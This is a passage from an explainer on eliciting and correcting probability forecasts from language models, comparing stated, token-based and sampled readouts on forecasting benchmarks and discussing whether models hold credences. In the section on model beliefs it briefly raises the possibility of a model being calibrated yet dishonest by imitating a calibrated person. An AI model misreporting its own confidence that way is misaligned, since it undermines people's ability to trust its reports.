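The corrected forecast is then q + d, because the correction removes c but not d. The sum of the answers determines c, which is half of 0.15 in our example, but gives no information about d. The table shows the result for different errors when the correct probability is 0.70.

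| Error | "Will the bank cut?" | "Will the bank not cut?" | Corrected probability of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points added to every "Yes" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Negated question misread | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| Retreat halfway to 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a cut overestimated | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The correction fully corrects the first error, makes a correct forecast worse in the second case and has no effect in the last two. If the model in our example actually assigns a cut a 70% chance, then 0.625 reports that probability less accurately than its original answer did. Dividing by the sum of the two answers instead gives 0.70 / 1.15, or about 0.61, but this method assumes that the bias inflated both answers by the same factor.

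A gap of 15 points may also be mostly noise. For the GPT-5.1 forecaster in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the average squared gap was 0.0468, equivalent to a gap of about 22 points. If each answer varies between runs by about 10.5 points, as estimated earlier for this forecaster, noise alone would give the sum of two answers a standard deviation of about 15 points. It is therefore worth repeating both questions several times before concluding that a model is biased.

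Equal weights make sense only if the two answers are about equally good. In that experiment, answers to the negated questions had a worse Brier score (0.176) than answers to the originals (0.152). We can calculate from these averages and the squared gap that the correction would have left the score at about 0.152, because the worse answers would have cancelled the benefit of a second estimate.

Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In one experiment, GPT-5.1 revised groups of related forecasts so that they satisfied all the rules of probability, but its Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.158.

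### Averaging over orders and dividing by a neutral prompt

One can correct for the order of options by asking the same question with the options in different positions and averaging each outcome's probability. Suppose the model would give a cut a probability of 0.70 if order had no effect, but being listed first doubles an option's odds and being listed second halves them. "Cut" then gets 0.82 when it comes first and 0.54 when it comes second, for a mean of 0.68. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly 0.70, because the doubling and halving cancel.

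Four options have 24 possible orders, but rotating the list needs only four prompts and puts each option in each position once. It doesn't balance which options are next to each other. Averaging can hide a complete failure, because a model that always chooses the first option will appear to give each of two outcomes a 50% chance when both orders are averaged. One should therefore look at the separate results before combining them.

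A neutral prompt measures a model's bias towards particular words. *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, introduced this method as contextual calibration. The first step is to replace the question with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and read the probabilities of the answers. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.60 and "No" 0.40 with the neutral prompt, and 0.78 and 0.22 with the real question. Dividing each answer's probability by its neutral probability gives 1.30 and 0.55, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.70.

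This correction relies on the neutral prompt measuring only bias and on the same bias affecting the real question, and neither is guaranteed. Suppose only 35% of the events that people ask about happen, and the model has learned this. It might reasonably give "Yes" a probability of 0.35 when the question is blank. If its answer of 0.70 to the real question is correct, the division will raise it to 0.81, because it treats useful background knowledge as bias. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to a number that the model writes.

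### Refitting on resolved questions

The corrections so far use only the model's own outputs. *Platt scaling* also uses outcomes. One collects the model's forecasts for questions that have been resolved, fits a curve that converts those forecasts into better ones, and applies the curve to new questions:

p̂ = σ(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logarithm converts the forecast p to log-odds, and the logistic function σ converts the result back to a probability. The values of a and b are usually chosen to minimise the log score on the resolved questions. If a is above 1, the curve pushes forecasts away from 50%, and if a is between 0 and 1, it pulls them closer. Changing b shifts all forecasts towards "Yes" or "No". With a = √3 and b = 0, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.81, and the 0.625 from the two-direction correction becomes 0.71.

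Refitting mainly corrects the scale of a model's probabilities, because the fitted curve adds no information about which events are more likely. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), refitting reduced the calibration error of the four models without extra training by a factor of 5 to 11, but changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.003. One version of Qwen3 still had a Brier score of 0.23 afterwards, not much better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

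The right values of a and b also depend on the forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* applied a = √3 to the mean of ten runs of a system using o3, which improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the curve to other questions from the same benchmark gave 0.1071, but fitting it to a different benchmark gave only 0.1104. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the same √3 made single runs of GPT-5.1 worse, raising the score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The models and questions differed, but averaging may explain part of this, since it pulls forecasts towards the middle and the single runs were not averaged.

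The same model may need different corrections for different questions. The forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a source of economic data, so the researchers tried adding a separate shift to b for each source, with a penalty to keep the shifts small. A 70% forecast of a rate cut could then be corrected to different numbers depending on the question's source. The researchers warn that their results on past questions may be optimistic, because the data used for fitting could still include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

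### Whose forecast is a corrected number?

A corrected number is the forecast of a system that includes the model, but some corrections stay closer to the model's own forecast than others. Refitting adds information about central banks from the resolved questions, which reversing the options does not. In the extreme case of a = 0, the curve returns the average outcome of the resolved questions whatever the model's output. The result could be well calibrated, but it would come entirely from the developer's records.

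The supervisor in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* is even further from the original forecaster, because it is a second model, trained on past outcomes, that reads GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and produces new probabilities. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the researchers withheld the reasoning. Much of the improvement therefore depended on the supervisor's judgement of the evidence, so crediting the result to GPT-5.1 alone would be misleading.

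Someone who only wants a good forecast of the March meeting can ignore this distinction. It matters when comparing forecasters, because a correction can improve people's forecasts too. When *AIA Forecaster* applied Platt scaling to the forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, the best value of a for them was 1.72, almost the same as √3. Needing such a correction is therefore only weak evidence of a fault peculiar to language models. A fair comparison should apply the same kind of correction to people and models, and report the uncorrected scores too.

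## Which kind of output has scored best on real events?

Comparisons of readouts on real events are scarce, and no single readout has scored best in all of them. On prediction-market questions, stated probabilities scored clearly better than counts of sampled answers. Token probabilities were more useful than stated confidence for identifying which predictions based on company news were reliable. Some of these differences reflect how researchers took the measurements, which can change a comparison even when the model and its answers stay the same.

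### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Kim and Kang also compared the token probabilities of their fixed answers with the models' stated confidence in them. With the bare question as the prompt, the ECEs of the two readouts differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the prompt that had originally produced the answers changed this difference by 0.287 on average and reversed which readout was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

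The prompt also affected how well the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, so it ranked answers better than the token probabilities from the bare question but worse than those from the original prompt.

An average over many tests can hide such a change. The mean ECE of the token probabilities was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, but the probabilities were mostly low in the first case and high in the second. The higher probabilities improved calibration where the model was usually right and worsened it where the model was usually wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out across the 20 combinations.

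Most of the change in ranking came from telling the models to reply with only a short guess. When Kim and Kang added that instruction, the token probabilities rose to match stated confidence on AUROC, although the prompt didn't mention confidence. Reporting only whether a prompt asked for a probability is therefore not enough.

These were factual questions, and forecasting questions avoid some of their difficulties. Kim and Kang had to decide whether an answer worded differently from the reference was correct, and a stricter rule changed the ECE difference by 0.181 on average when the prompt was the bare question. A forecasting question about a rate cut normally defines in advance what counts as one. Wording also matters less when the reply is "Yes" or "No". When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, changing the prompt never changed which output scored better on AUROC,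 but it greatly affected calibration for one of the five models.

A fair comparison of two readouts on forecasts also requires the same news up to the same date and the same number of model calls for both, because averaging ten runs improves a stated probability too. If the evaluator corrects one readout using resolved questions, they should correct the other in the same way. They should also score both on the same questions, including those on which one readout fails to produce a usable number.

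### Stated probabilities and counted answers

The main comparison on future events comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark Yang and colleagues built from live prediction markets. On a subset of 100 events, they tested five models with their default request for a probability and seven alternatives. Three alternatives reworded the request, and a fourth averaged the forecasts from all four wordings. A fifth also asked for the probability of the opposite outcome and combined the two answers. The last two had the model answer "Yes" or "No" ten times. One took the share of "Yes" answers as the forecast, and the other gave more weight to answers with higher stated confidence.

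The table shows the Brier score of four of the methods, with the ECE in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Stated, default | Stated, both directions | Share of ten answers | Share weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 (0.020) | 0.158 (0.023) | 0.239 (0.071) | 0.181 (0.046) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 (0.036) | 0.164 (0.031) | 0.231 (0.110) | 0.201 (0.067) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 (0.046) | 0.165 (0.028) | 0.241 (0.071) | 0.189 (0.050) |
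| Grok 4 | 0.186 (0.117) | 0.180 (0.101) | 0.238 (0.115) | 0.205 (0.091) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 (0.153) | 0.203 (0.140) | 0.267 (0.129) | 0.214 (0.125) |

The stated probability had a better Brier score than the share of "Yes" answers for every model, by 0.052 to 0.074. Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of these scores at about 0.01, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The stated probability did better with one call per question than the share did with ten. For four of the models, the share scored only slightly better than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, and for Llama 4 Scout it scored worse.

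Yang and colleagues suggest that the counts did badly partly because ten answers can only give probabilities in steps of 0.1. But the sampling error calculated earlier, at most 0.025, already includes the effect of these steps, and it explains less than half of the gap for every model. The rest probably comes from models giving their best guess each time.

Weighting the answers by confidence removed about two thirds of the gap on average, which suggests that the stated confidences contained information missing from the "Yes" and "No" answers. But if the method just adds up the weights on each side, ten "Yes" answers with a confidence of 60% each would produce a forecast of 100%, because there would be no weight on "No".

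The calibration results are less clear. The share of "Yes" answers had a higher calibration error than the default stated probability for three models and a slightly lower one for Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Someone who compared only calibration error would choose the share of "Yes" answers for those two models, although its Brier score was much worse.

The calibration errors of the counts are also surprisingly small. If a model gave the same answer all ten times to every question, every forecast would be 0 or 1, and the Brier score and the ECE would both equal the share of forecasts that were wrong. For GPT-5, however, the Brier score is 0.239 and the ECE is 0.071. The ten answers may often have been divided, which would also explain why weighting them helped so much. Or the two scores may weight the questions differently. A single event can contain many yes-or-no questions, such as one for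 each team that could win a championship. The full benchmark has 72,136 questions in 1,367 events, or about 53 per event, so averaging over events could give a very different result from averaging over questions.

Rewording the request for a probability moved no model's Brier score by more than 0.010 from the default, whether the new prompt was shorter, longer or rewritten by Grok 4. The choice between a stated probability and a count made at least five times as much difference. Kim and Kang found large prompt effects, but they measured token probabilities on factual questions, so the two results are compatible.

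Asking in both directions improved the Brier score for four of the five models and the calibration error for four, though not the same four. Yang and colleagues take the better calibration as evidence that models are overconfident in "Yes". This evidence is weak, because the method also averages two answers, which reduces random error whatever its direction. Averaging over four wordings, without reversing the question, improved the Brier score for all five models and calibration for three.

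### What market prices could explain

Prophet Arena gave its models recent prediction-market prices along with the news. If a contract that pays a dollar when the bank cuts its rate trades at 70 cents, the market is forecasting a cut with a probability of roughly 70%. A model asked for a probability can copy that figure, but a model asked for "Yes" or "No" can use it only to pick the likelier outcome, so its answer doesn't distinguish 70% from 95%.

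Suppose a model has no opinion of its own and the market prices are correct. For a cut with a 70% chance, copying the price gives the expected Brier score of 0.21 calculated earlier, and answering "Yes" all ten times gives 0.30. More generally, if correct prices q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, copying them scores

∫₀¹ q(1 − q) dq = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

and always naming the likelier outcome scores

∫₀¹ min(q, 1 − q) dq = 1/4 = 0.25

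These are close to GPT-5's actual scores of 0.165 and 0.239. The match may be a coincidence, since real prices may not be spread evenly. But a model could produce a gap of this size without being able to estimate or report any belief of its own.

However, the models did more than copy the market prices. Given the same prices and news, they often made very different forecasts, and on the full benchmark, 18 of the 23 models had a lower calibration error than the prices. Repeating both readouts without the prices would show how much of the advantage of stated probabilities depends on them. The advantage might well remain, because news reports also contain more information than a "Yes" or "No" can express.

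The comparison shows that a stated probability is better than counting ten short answers, at least when prices are visible. It doesn't include token probabilities, so we can't tell from it whether a stated probability is also better than reading the probability of "Yes" directly.

### Token probabilities for the outcomes of conversations

In 2024, Sicilia and colleagues compared the probability that older models gave the token "yes" with the probability the models stated. The models forecast outcomes such as deals and personal attacks in eight sets of conversations, which included bargaining over goods, arguments between Wikipedia editors and court hearings.

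They tested the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 without further training, and the 7-billion-parameter version after further training on conversation outcomes. The table shows the average Brier scores. Where they tried several ways of training the stated forecasts, it shows the best score.

| Llama 2 model | Token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, uncorrected | 0.661 | 0.250 |
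| 70B, refitted on resolved cases | 0.229 | 0.220 |
| 7B, trained, familiar kinds of conversation | 0.210 | 0.228 |
| 7B, trained on four times as much data, familiar kinds | 0.196 | 0.228 |
| 7B, trained on four times as much data, unfamiliar kinds | 0.233 | 0.236 |

The uncorrected token probabilities scored very poorly. Their Brier score stayed at 0.661 even when the prompt included the usual frequency of the outcome, so they barely responded to relevant information. One possible reason is that the model rarely began its reply with the exact token "yes", which would keep the forecasts close to zero. Forecasts that are always close to zero have a Brier score about equal to the share of events that happen, whatever the prompt contains.

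Refitting removed most of the difference between the readouts, so the large gap in the first row came mainly from differences in scale. After refitting, the token probabilities were still slightly less accurate than always forecasting the average outcome, and the stated probabilities were slightly more accurate, so neither readout contained much information about individual conversations.

Training on outcomes reversed the ranking. The researchers trained the 7B model to give a higher probability to "yes" for conversations where the outcome occurred and to "no" for those where it didn't. On the kinds of conversation included in its training, its token probabilities then did clearly better than the stated probabilities of models trained to write a number. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

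This reversal doesn't isolate the effect of the readout, because the training methods also differed. Token probabilities can be trained directly on the log score. A written number has to be parsed first, so the researchers used reinforcement learning for most of the stated forecasts. This made those forecasts less varied. Their standard deviation was about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for the trained token probabilities, so they distinguished less between conversations.

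The advantage of token probabilities also depended on familiar material. After the larger round of training, the 7B Llama model's token probabilities and stated probabilities scored almost equally on new kinds of conversation without refitting. The stated probabilities were better on the most unfamiliar group of conversations. For the two other small models, stated probabilities were better on average across all the new kinds.

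A developer with many resolved cases of the same type might therefore do best by training the token probability of "Yes". Sicilia and colleagues' results apply less to a current model that reasons before answering, because the reasoning usually determines the final token.

### Confidence in the effect of company news

Chen and colleagues found that token probabilities beat stated confidence in a task with real outcomes, though they measured success by investment returns instead of a forecasting score. GPT-4o labelled company news "A" (good for the share price) or "B" (bad). To get token confidence, they divided the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B", then measured how far the result was from 50%.

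In the first experiment, the researchers sorted 100,000 news items by this confidence and checked the answers against the same day's change in share price. GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time in the most confident fifth and about 51% of the time in the least confident fifth. The items all appeared after the model's official training cutoff, so its training data shouldn't have included the price changes.

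The token probabilities were useful for ranking answers but were poor forecasts. Most were close to 0% or 100%, yet even the most confident fifth of answers were right less than two thirds of the time.

The second experiment compared the readouts directly. GPT-4o judged overnight news and wrote its confidence after the letter, so both readouts came from the same reply. The researchers simulated trading from October 2023 to December 2024, buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news. They then repeated the simulation using only high-confidence judgements, choosing the confidence threshold each month from the previous three months' results.

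They compared the strategies by *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. The ratio was 4.24 when they used all the news, 5.15 when they used only news with high token confidence, and 3.71 when they used only news with high stated confidence. The improvement from token confidence was statistically significant, but the decline with stated confidence was not, so the results suggest that stated confidence didn't help but don't show that it did harm.

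One reason may be that GPT-4o used so few different numbers. It stated a confidence of 0.8 in more than 35% of cases, which made it hard to separate the least reliable judgements from the rest. The threshold for stated confidence excluded only about 5% of the news on average, compared with 18% for token confidence. Averaging several stated numbers might have produced a finer ranking but would have required more calls to the model.

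A Sharpe ratio is also an indirect test of a forecast, because it depends on the size of price changes and the number of different shares the strategy holds, as well as on how often the model is right. The simulated returns exclude trading costs, which would be high for a strategy that changes its holdings every day.

These results don't contradict Prophet Arena's. Chen and colleagues showed that token probabilities ranked one-letter answers better than stated confidence did when the model answered without reasoning, while Yang and colleagues showed that stated probabilities had better Brier scores than counts. GPT-4o also stated its confidence in its own answer, whereas Prophet Arena's models stated the probability of an event. For the March meeting, one could use token probabilities to rank a model's quick guesses about many central banks without treating any of those probabilities as the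 chance of a cut.

### Changes in a forecast after news

A good readout should also move by the right amount when news arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested this with 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news report. Six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered each question with and without the report. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the average forecast of Metaculus users.

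Neither kind of forecast was clearly better. Stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the human forecasts in 22% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, and token-based forecasts did so in 21% to 34%. Staying unchanged counted as a third direction. Stated forecasts were ahead for all six models, but always by less than one percentage point.

The token-based number, however, was the average probability of all the tokens in the model's answer, not the probability of the event. Suppose a model is asked whether there will be a rate cut. It answers "No" with a probability of 0.9 before reading a report on falling inflation, and "Yes" with a probability of 0.9 afterwards. Its forecast has reversed, but the average token probability is 0.9 both times. To track this change, the researchers would have needed the probability of "Yes" in both cases.

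Yuan and colleagues also counted any change in a stated forecast as a movement, but counted a change in the token-based number only if it was at least five percentage points. These different thresholds could easily explain a difference of less than one point between the two readouts.

The human reference has a problem that affects both readouts. The researchers converted the crowd's probability P with the formula

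h = σ((ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2)

where σ is again the logistic function. A crowd probability of 70% becomes about 0.62, and even 100% becomes only 0.73. They rescaled the models' answers to the whole range from 0 to 1 without this compression. A model that agreed exactly with the crowd would therefore still appear to move by the wrong amount.

In a more informative test from the same paper, the researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model whether a report should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Its answers agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the researchers subtracted one stated forecast from another. Subtracting two noisy numbers can lose a change that the model reports when asked directly. But "up" is not a probability, so it would not show whether a cut had become 55% or 95% likely.

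### How well do stated forecasts score now?

Prophet Arena and two more recent benchmarks normally take a model's stated probabilities as its forecast. Others, such as FutureX and FutureBench, don't collect probabilities, according to Yang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. A model can do well on benchmarks of that kind by always naming the likelier outcome, without showing how likely it considers that outcome.

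On the full set of Prophet Arena events, which ended in October 2025, the best model was GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market prices, a difference well within the margin of error. In the benchmark's simulated betting, though, every model lost money on average, and the best one got back about 98 cents for each dollar bet.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no news, prices or other information. On the questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which was 11% to 15% better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the average outcome. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 0.210, which was not significantly better than that baseline, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored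 0.234, which was worse.

Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. On the same questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, a small but statistically significant difference. All of these models now have successors, so the result may not apply to the best current systems.

The questions did not come entirely after the training data of three of the four Claude models, although Li and colleagues describe them that way. The training data of Sonnet 4.6, for example, extended to January 2026. Some outcomes may therefore have leaked into training. Leaks don't seem to have helped much, since the best score came from Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in about March 2025. Sonnet 4.6 also gave a usable number for only 1,152 of about 1,500 questions, so its score would be misleading if the remaining questions were unusually hard or easy.

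Access to information can affect a forecast's score as much as the choice of output. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 216 Polymarket questions, with and without a search tool limited to Reddit posts from before a cutoff date. The cutoff was one day before each market closed, or earlier if the archive of posts ended sooner. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, lowering Qwen3-32B's from 0.234 to 0.179. That gain of 0.055 is about as large as the gap between stated probabilities and counts in Prophet Arena.

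That gain is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues kept only questions that Reddit had covered well, and they used Qwen3-32B to judge the coverage, partly by how strongly earlier posts supported the outcome that occurred. Qwen3-32B was also the model whose score improved most in relative terms. Even so, the experiment illustrates why two readouts should be compared only when both are based on the same evidence.

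Human experts may still be better forecasters than language models. Li and colleagues cite results from 2025 in which experts beat the leading models on ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. Later models may have narrowed or closed that gap.

Scores from different benchmarks can't show which readout is best, because the questions differ too much in difficulty. The stated probabilities of OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 on Lu's Metaculus questions and 0.188 in Prophet Arena. Within Prophet Arena, GPT-5's score improved from 0.179 to 0.128 when the researchers reduced the share of sports events to a quarter. A new readout tested only on the second set of events would have looked much better than the old one, even if it was no better on the same events.

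A benchmark that uses only stated probabilities can show that they contain useful information, but not that they are the best readout, because it doesn't compare them with any other. Opus 4.1's stated probabilities scored 0.183, but the share of its "Yes" answers on the same questions might have scored 0.24 or 0.17. Li and colleagues could also have read the two Qwen models' probability of "Yes", since anyone can run these models and see their token probabilities. One more yes-or-no prompt per question would have given a direct comparison on 3,000 events, with no market prices for the models to copy.

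## Does any of these outputs show what the model believes?

The best forecast of an event can differ from the model's own estimate. Suppose a model puts the chance of a March rate cut at 70%, but a developer has found that 81% of the events to which it gives 70% happen. The corrected 81% is the better forecast, although the model's own estimate is still 70%. Someone deciding when to take out a mortgage needs the better forecast, but checking whether the model is honest requires the model's own estimate and some reason to think that it has one.

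A degree of belief in a proposition, such as "the bank will cut its rate in March", is a *credence*. Some philosophers, called mentalists, think a credence is a real mental state that, together with what the person wants, causes behaviour. Others, called behaviourists, think it is a number that an observer works out from the person's choices. For a behaviourist, if someone will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bank cuts its rate, and their other choices fit the same pattern, their credence is 0.7, whatever is going on in their head. A model's choices could therefore be enough to establish its credence for a behaviourist, but not for a mentalist.

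### Do researchers mean it literally?

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers attribute credences (degrees of belief) to language models, they generally mean that the models literally have these mental states. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, current methods of measuring them may not work.

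They argue for the literal reading by ruling out two others. "Confidence" can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence to models about many kinds of facts, not only about which word comes next. It also can't mean any useful probability extracted from a model. If it did, good calibration would be enough for honesty, but Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated and still dishonest, by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model has its own confidence to misreport.

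Papers differ in how they use the word "belief". *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats a model's output distribution as direct access to its internal beliefs. *BASIL* (2025), which tests whether models give in too easily to users, uses "beliefs" for the probabilities a model states, but expressly doesn't assume that they match anything inside the model.

The argument that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that credences might best explain what the models can do. A model that uses text commands to find its way around a simulated environment, and then describes the layout, may have internal states that represent how likely various layouts are. Keeling and Street think this conclusion is premature, because learned patterns in language could explain the same ability. They give more weight to experiments with probes, which are small programs trained to predict from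 a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and a signal that a statement is true does not by itself amount to a degree of confidence.

### Objections to each way of measuring credence

When a model states its confidence, the number is drawn at random from several it might have written. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly show a credence. But the randomness only adds noise, which is easy to reduce by asking many times. They suggest that if nearly all of 100 reports fall between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 95% is plausible. Repetition wouldn't help if all the reports were wrong in the same direction, or if they expressed something other than the model's confidence.

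Keeling and Street object to counting how often a model gives each answer because the result depends on the temperature and the sampling method. The user chooses these, whereas a credence would have to be stored in the model. The best reply is to use a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which leave the learned probabilities unchanged. Keeling and Street accept this but point out that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. There is good reason to expect a mismatch for yes-or-no answers, since a model may give its best guess every time. A match is easier to explain when the model is repeatedly asked to state a probability, because a model trying to report a credence of 0.7 should write numbers close to 70%.

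Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they belong to words while credences belong to propositions. A *bridge principle* is a rule for getting from one to the other. Suppose that the reply to "Will the central bank cut its rate in March?" starts with "Yes" with probability 0.55, with a synonym such as "Absolutely" 0.05, with "No" 0.05, with "Probably" 0.20 and with something irrelevant 0.15. Keeling and Street consider three principles, which give these results:

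| Bridge principle | Credence in a cut |
|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Additive: "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.60 |
| Normalised: the same sum, divided by the total for "Yes", "No" and their synonyms | 0.92 |

The simple principle arbitrarily favours one word. Under the additive principle, the credences in "cut" and "no cut" add up to only 0.65. The normalised principle makes them add up to 1 but leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question. Counting "Probably" as 0.7 of a "Yes" would give a credence of 0.87. But this combines the probability of a reply with the probability the reply expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious justification for any such combination.

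A prompt that allows only "Yes" or "No" would largely avoid these problems. It wouldn't answer their remaining objection, that "Will the bank cut its rate?" and "Is it true that the bank will cut its rate?" can produce different probabilities. Averaging over many wordings would give a single number, but someone would still have to explain why that average is the model's credence.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, made the weaker assumption that if a model gives one answer a higher probability than another, it also has a higher credence in that answer. This assumption can hold even when the output probabilities are too concentrated. But it fails for a coin toss, where GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of 0.999 even though it could state the correct odds.

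### Can a model report its own probabilities?

Another dispute is whether asking a model for its token probabilities reveals them. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing what a model knows about language. One was to read the probabilities of words or sentences directly. The other was to ask a question, such as which word was most likely to come next, and read the probabilities of the possible replies. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The direct measurements nearly always gave better results, and the two methods agreed less as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

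Hu and Levy assumed that a perfect model would give the next word the same probabilities either way. They compared the gap between the two results to the linguistic distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion). On this view, a model may have the right information in its token probabilities but be unable to use it to answer a question about language. Wagner and Abend replied that continuing a text and answering a question about it are different tasks, so the gap isn't a fault in the model.

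Their reply works well for the first of Hu and Levy's experiments, which scored the log probability of a sentence's actual last word. If a sentence continues with "are" 70% of the time, a model that correctly answers "are" with probability 0.99 will get a worse log score on average than one that gives it 0.7. The reply works less well for the experiments that scored accuracy. In one of these, the model had to choose whether an archer released "the arrow" or "the interview". It was marked correct if it gave the sensible word the higher probability, so raising that probability from 0.7 to 0.99 would make no difference. Yet direct measurement was usually more accurate here too, although the two strongest models did relatively well with one of the question prompts. The difference between the tasks can explain why the probabilities differ, but we need something like Hu and Levy's gap between knowledge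 and use to explain the wrong choices.

Hu and Levy's results don't show that a model's token probabilities are closer to its credence in a rate cut than the probabilities it states. They were studying knowledge of language, and the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is a natural measure of that. But the probability of a phrase about the central bank also depends on how people write about central banks. The models were already old at the time of the study, and the prompts included no worked examples.

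### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

If a model has credences, one might expect them to obey the rules of probability, or be *coherent*. The usual argument for coherence is about bets. Suppose a model's outputs give a probability of 0.70 to a cut and 0.45 to no cut, and a bettor uses these as fair prices for tickets that each pay $1 if their outcome happens. The bettor would be willing to buy both tickets for $1.15 and would get back exactly $1, whatever the bank did. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and one exists whenever the probabilities break the rules.

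An early test found widespread incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. For example,

P(rain) + P(cold but no rain) − P(rain or cold) = 0

For all four models, sums of this kind were usually above zero, as they are for people. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent. When the researchers repeated a question five times, the answers varied most when their average was near 50%, which is also true of people.

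A model with coherent beliefs could produce this pattern if its reports distorted them. Suppose its credences for the three events are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so that the sum (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7) is zero, but each report moves a fifth of the way towards 50%. The model then writes 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, which gives a sum of 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this kind of explanation, in which every judgement mixes an underlying probability with a prior centred on one half. They concede that the data also fit a rival theory based on random noise. A model with no beliefs that always wrote 50% would also produce a positive sum, though a larger one of 0.5.

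*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may fail such a test either because its beliefs break the rules or because the method of measurement doesn't transmit them faithfully. Averaging repeated answers would remove random errors in the reports but not a steady pull towards 50%, so a violation that remains could still have either cause.

It is also hard to decide which answers have to agree. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looked for three kinds of Dutch book: different probabilities for different descriptions of the same event, a lower probability for a broader event than for a narrower one it included, and probabilities for an event and its opposite that didn't add up to one. Passing these checks means more when the answers come from separate conversations, because a model that has already given an event 70% can make its next answer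 coherent by subtracting from 100. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for the whole test, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

Larger models are generally more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which they broke rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones. But coherence is a modest requirement, since a model could pass the negation test by giving every central bank a 30% chance of a cut and a 70% chance of no cut, without considering any of the banks.

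### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

For a behaviourist, the important test is whether the stated probability fits the model's choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Without assuming anything about how the model weighs different mistakes, they tested two conditions that should hold for almost any reasonable decision-maker.

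One condition is that the stated probability contains everything the model's choices reveal about the outcome. Suppose a model writes "70%" before each of 200 central bank meetings. In separate conversations, it advises borrowers to wait for a cut before 100 of the meetings and not to wait before the others. If banks cut at 80 of the first 100 meetings and 60 of the others, the stated probability is perfectly calibrated but fails this condition, because the advice contains information about cuts that the probability leaves out. The other condition is that a higher stated probability should make the model more likely to choose actions that suit the event. Without it, a model that picked both its probabilities and its actions at random would pass.

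Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained information about the diagnosis that was missing from their stated probabilities. The difference was small for the strongest models.

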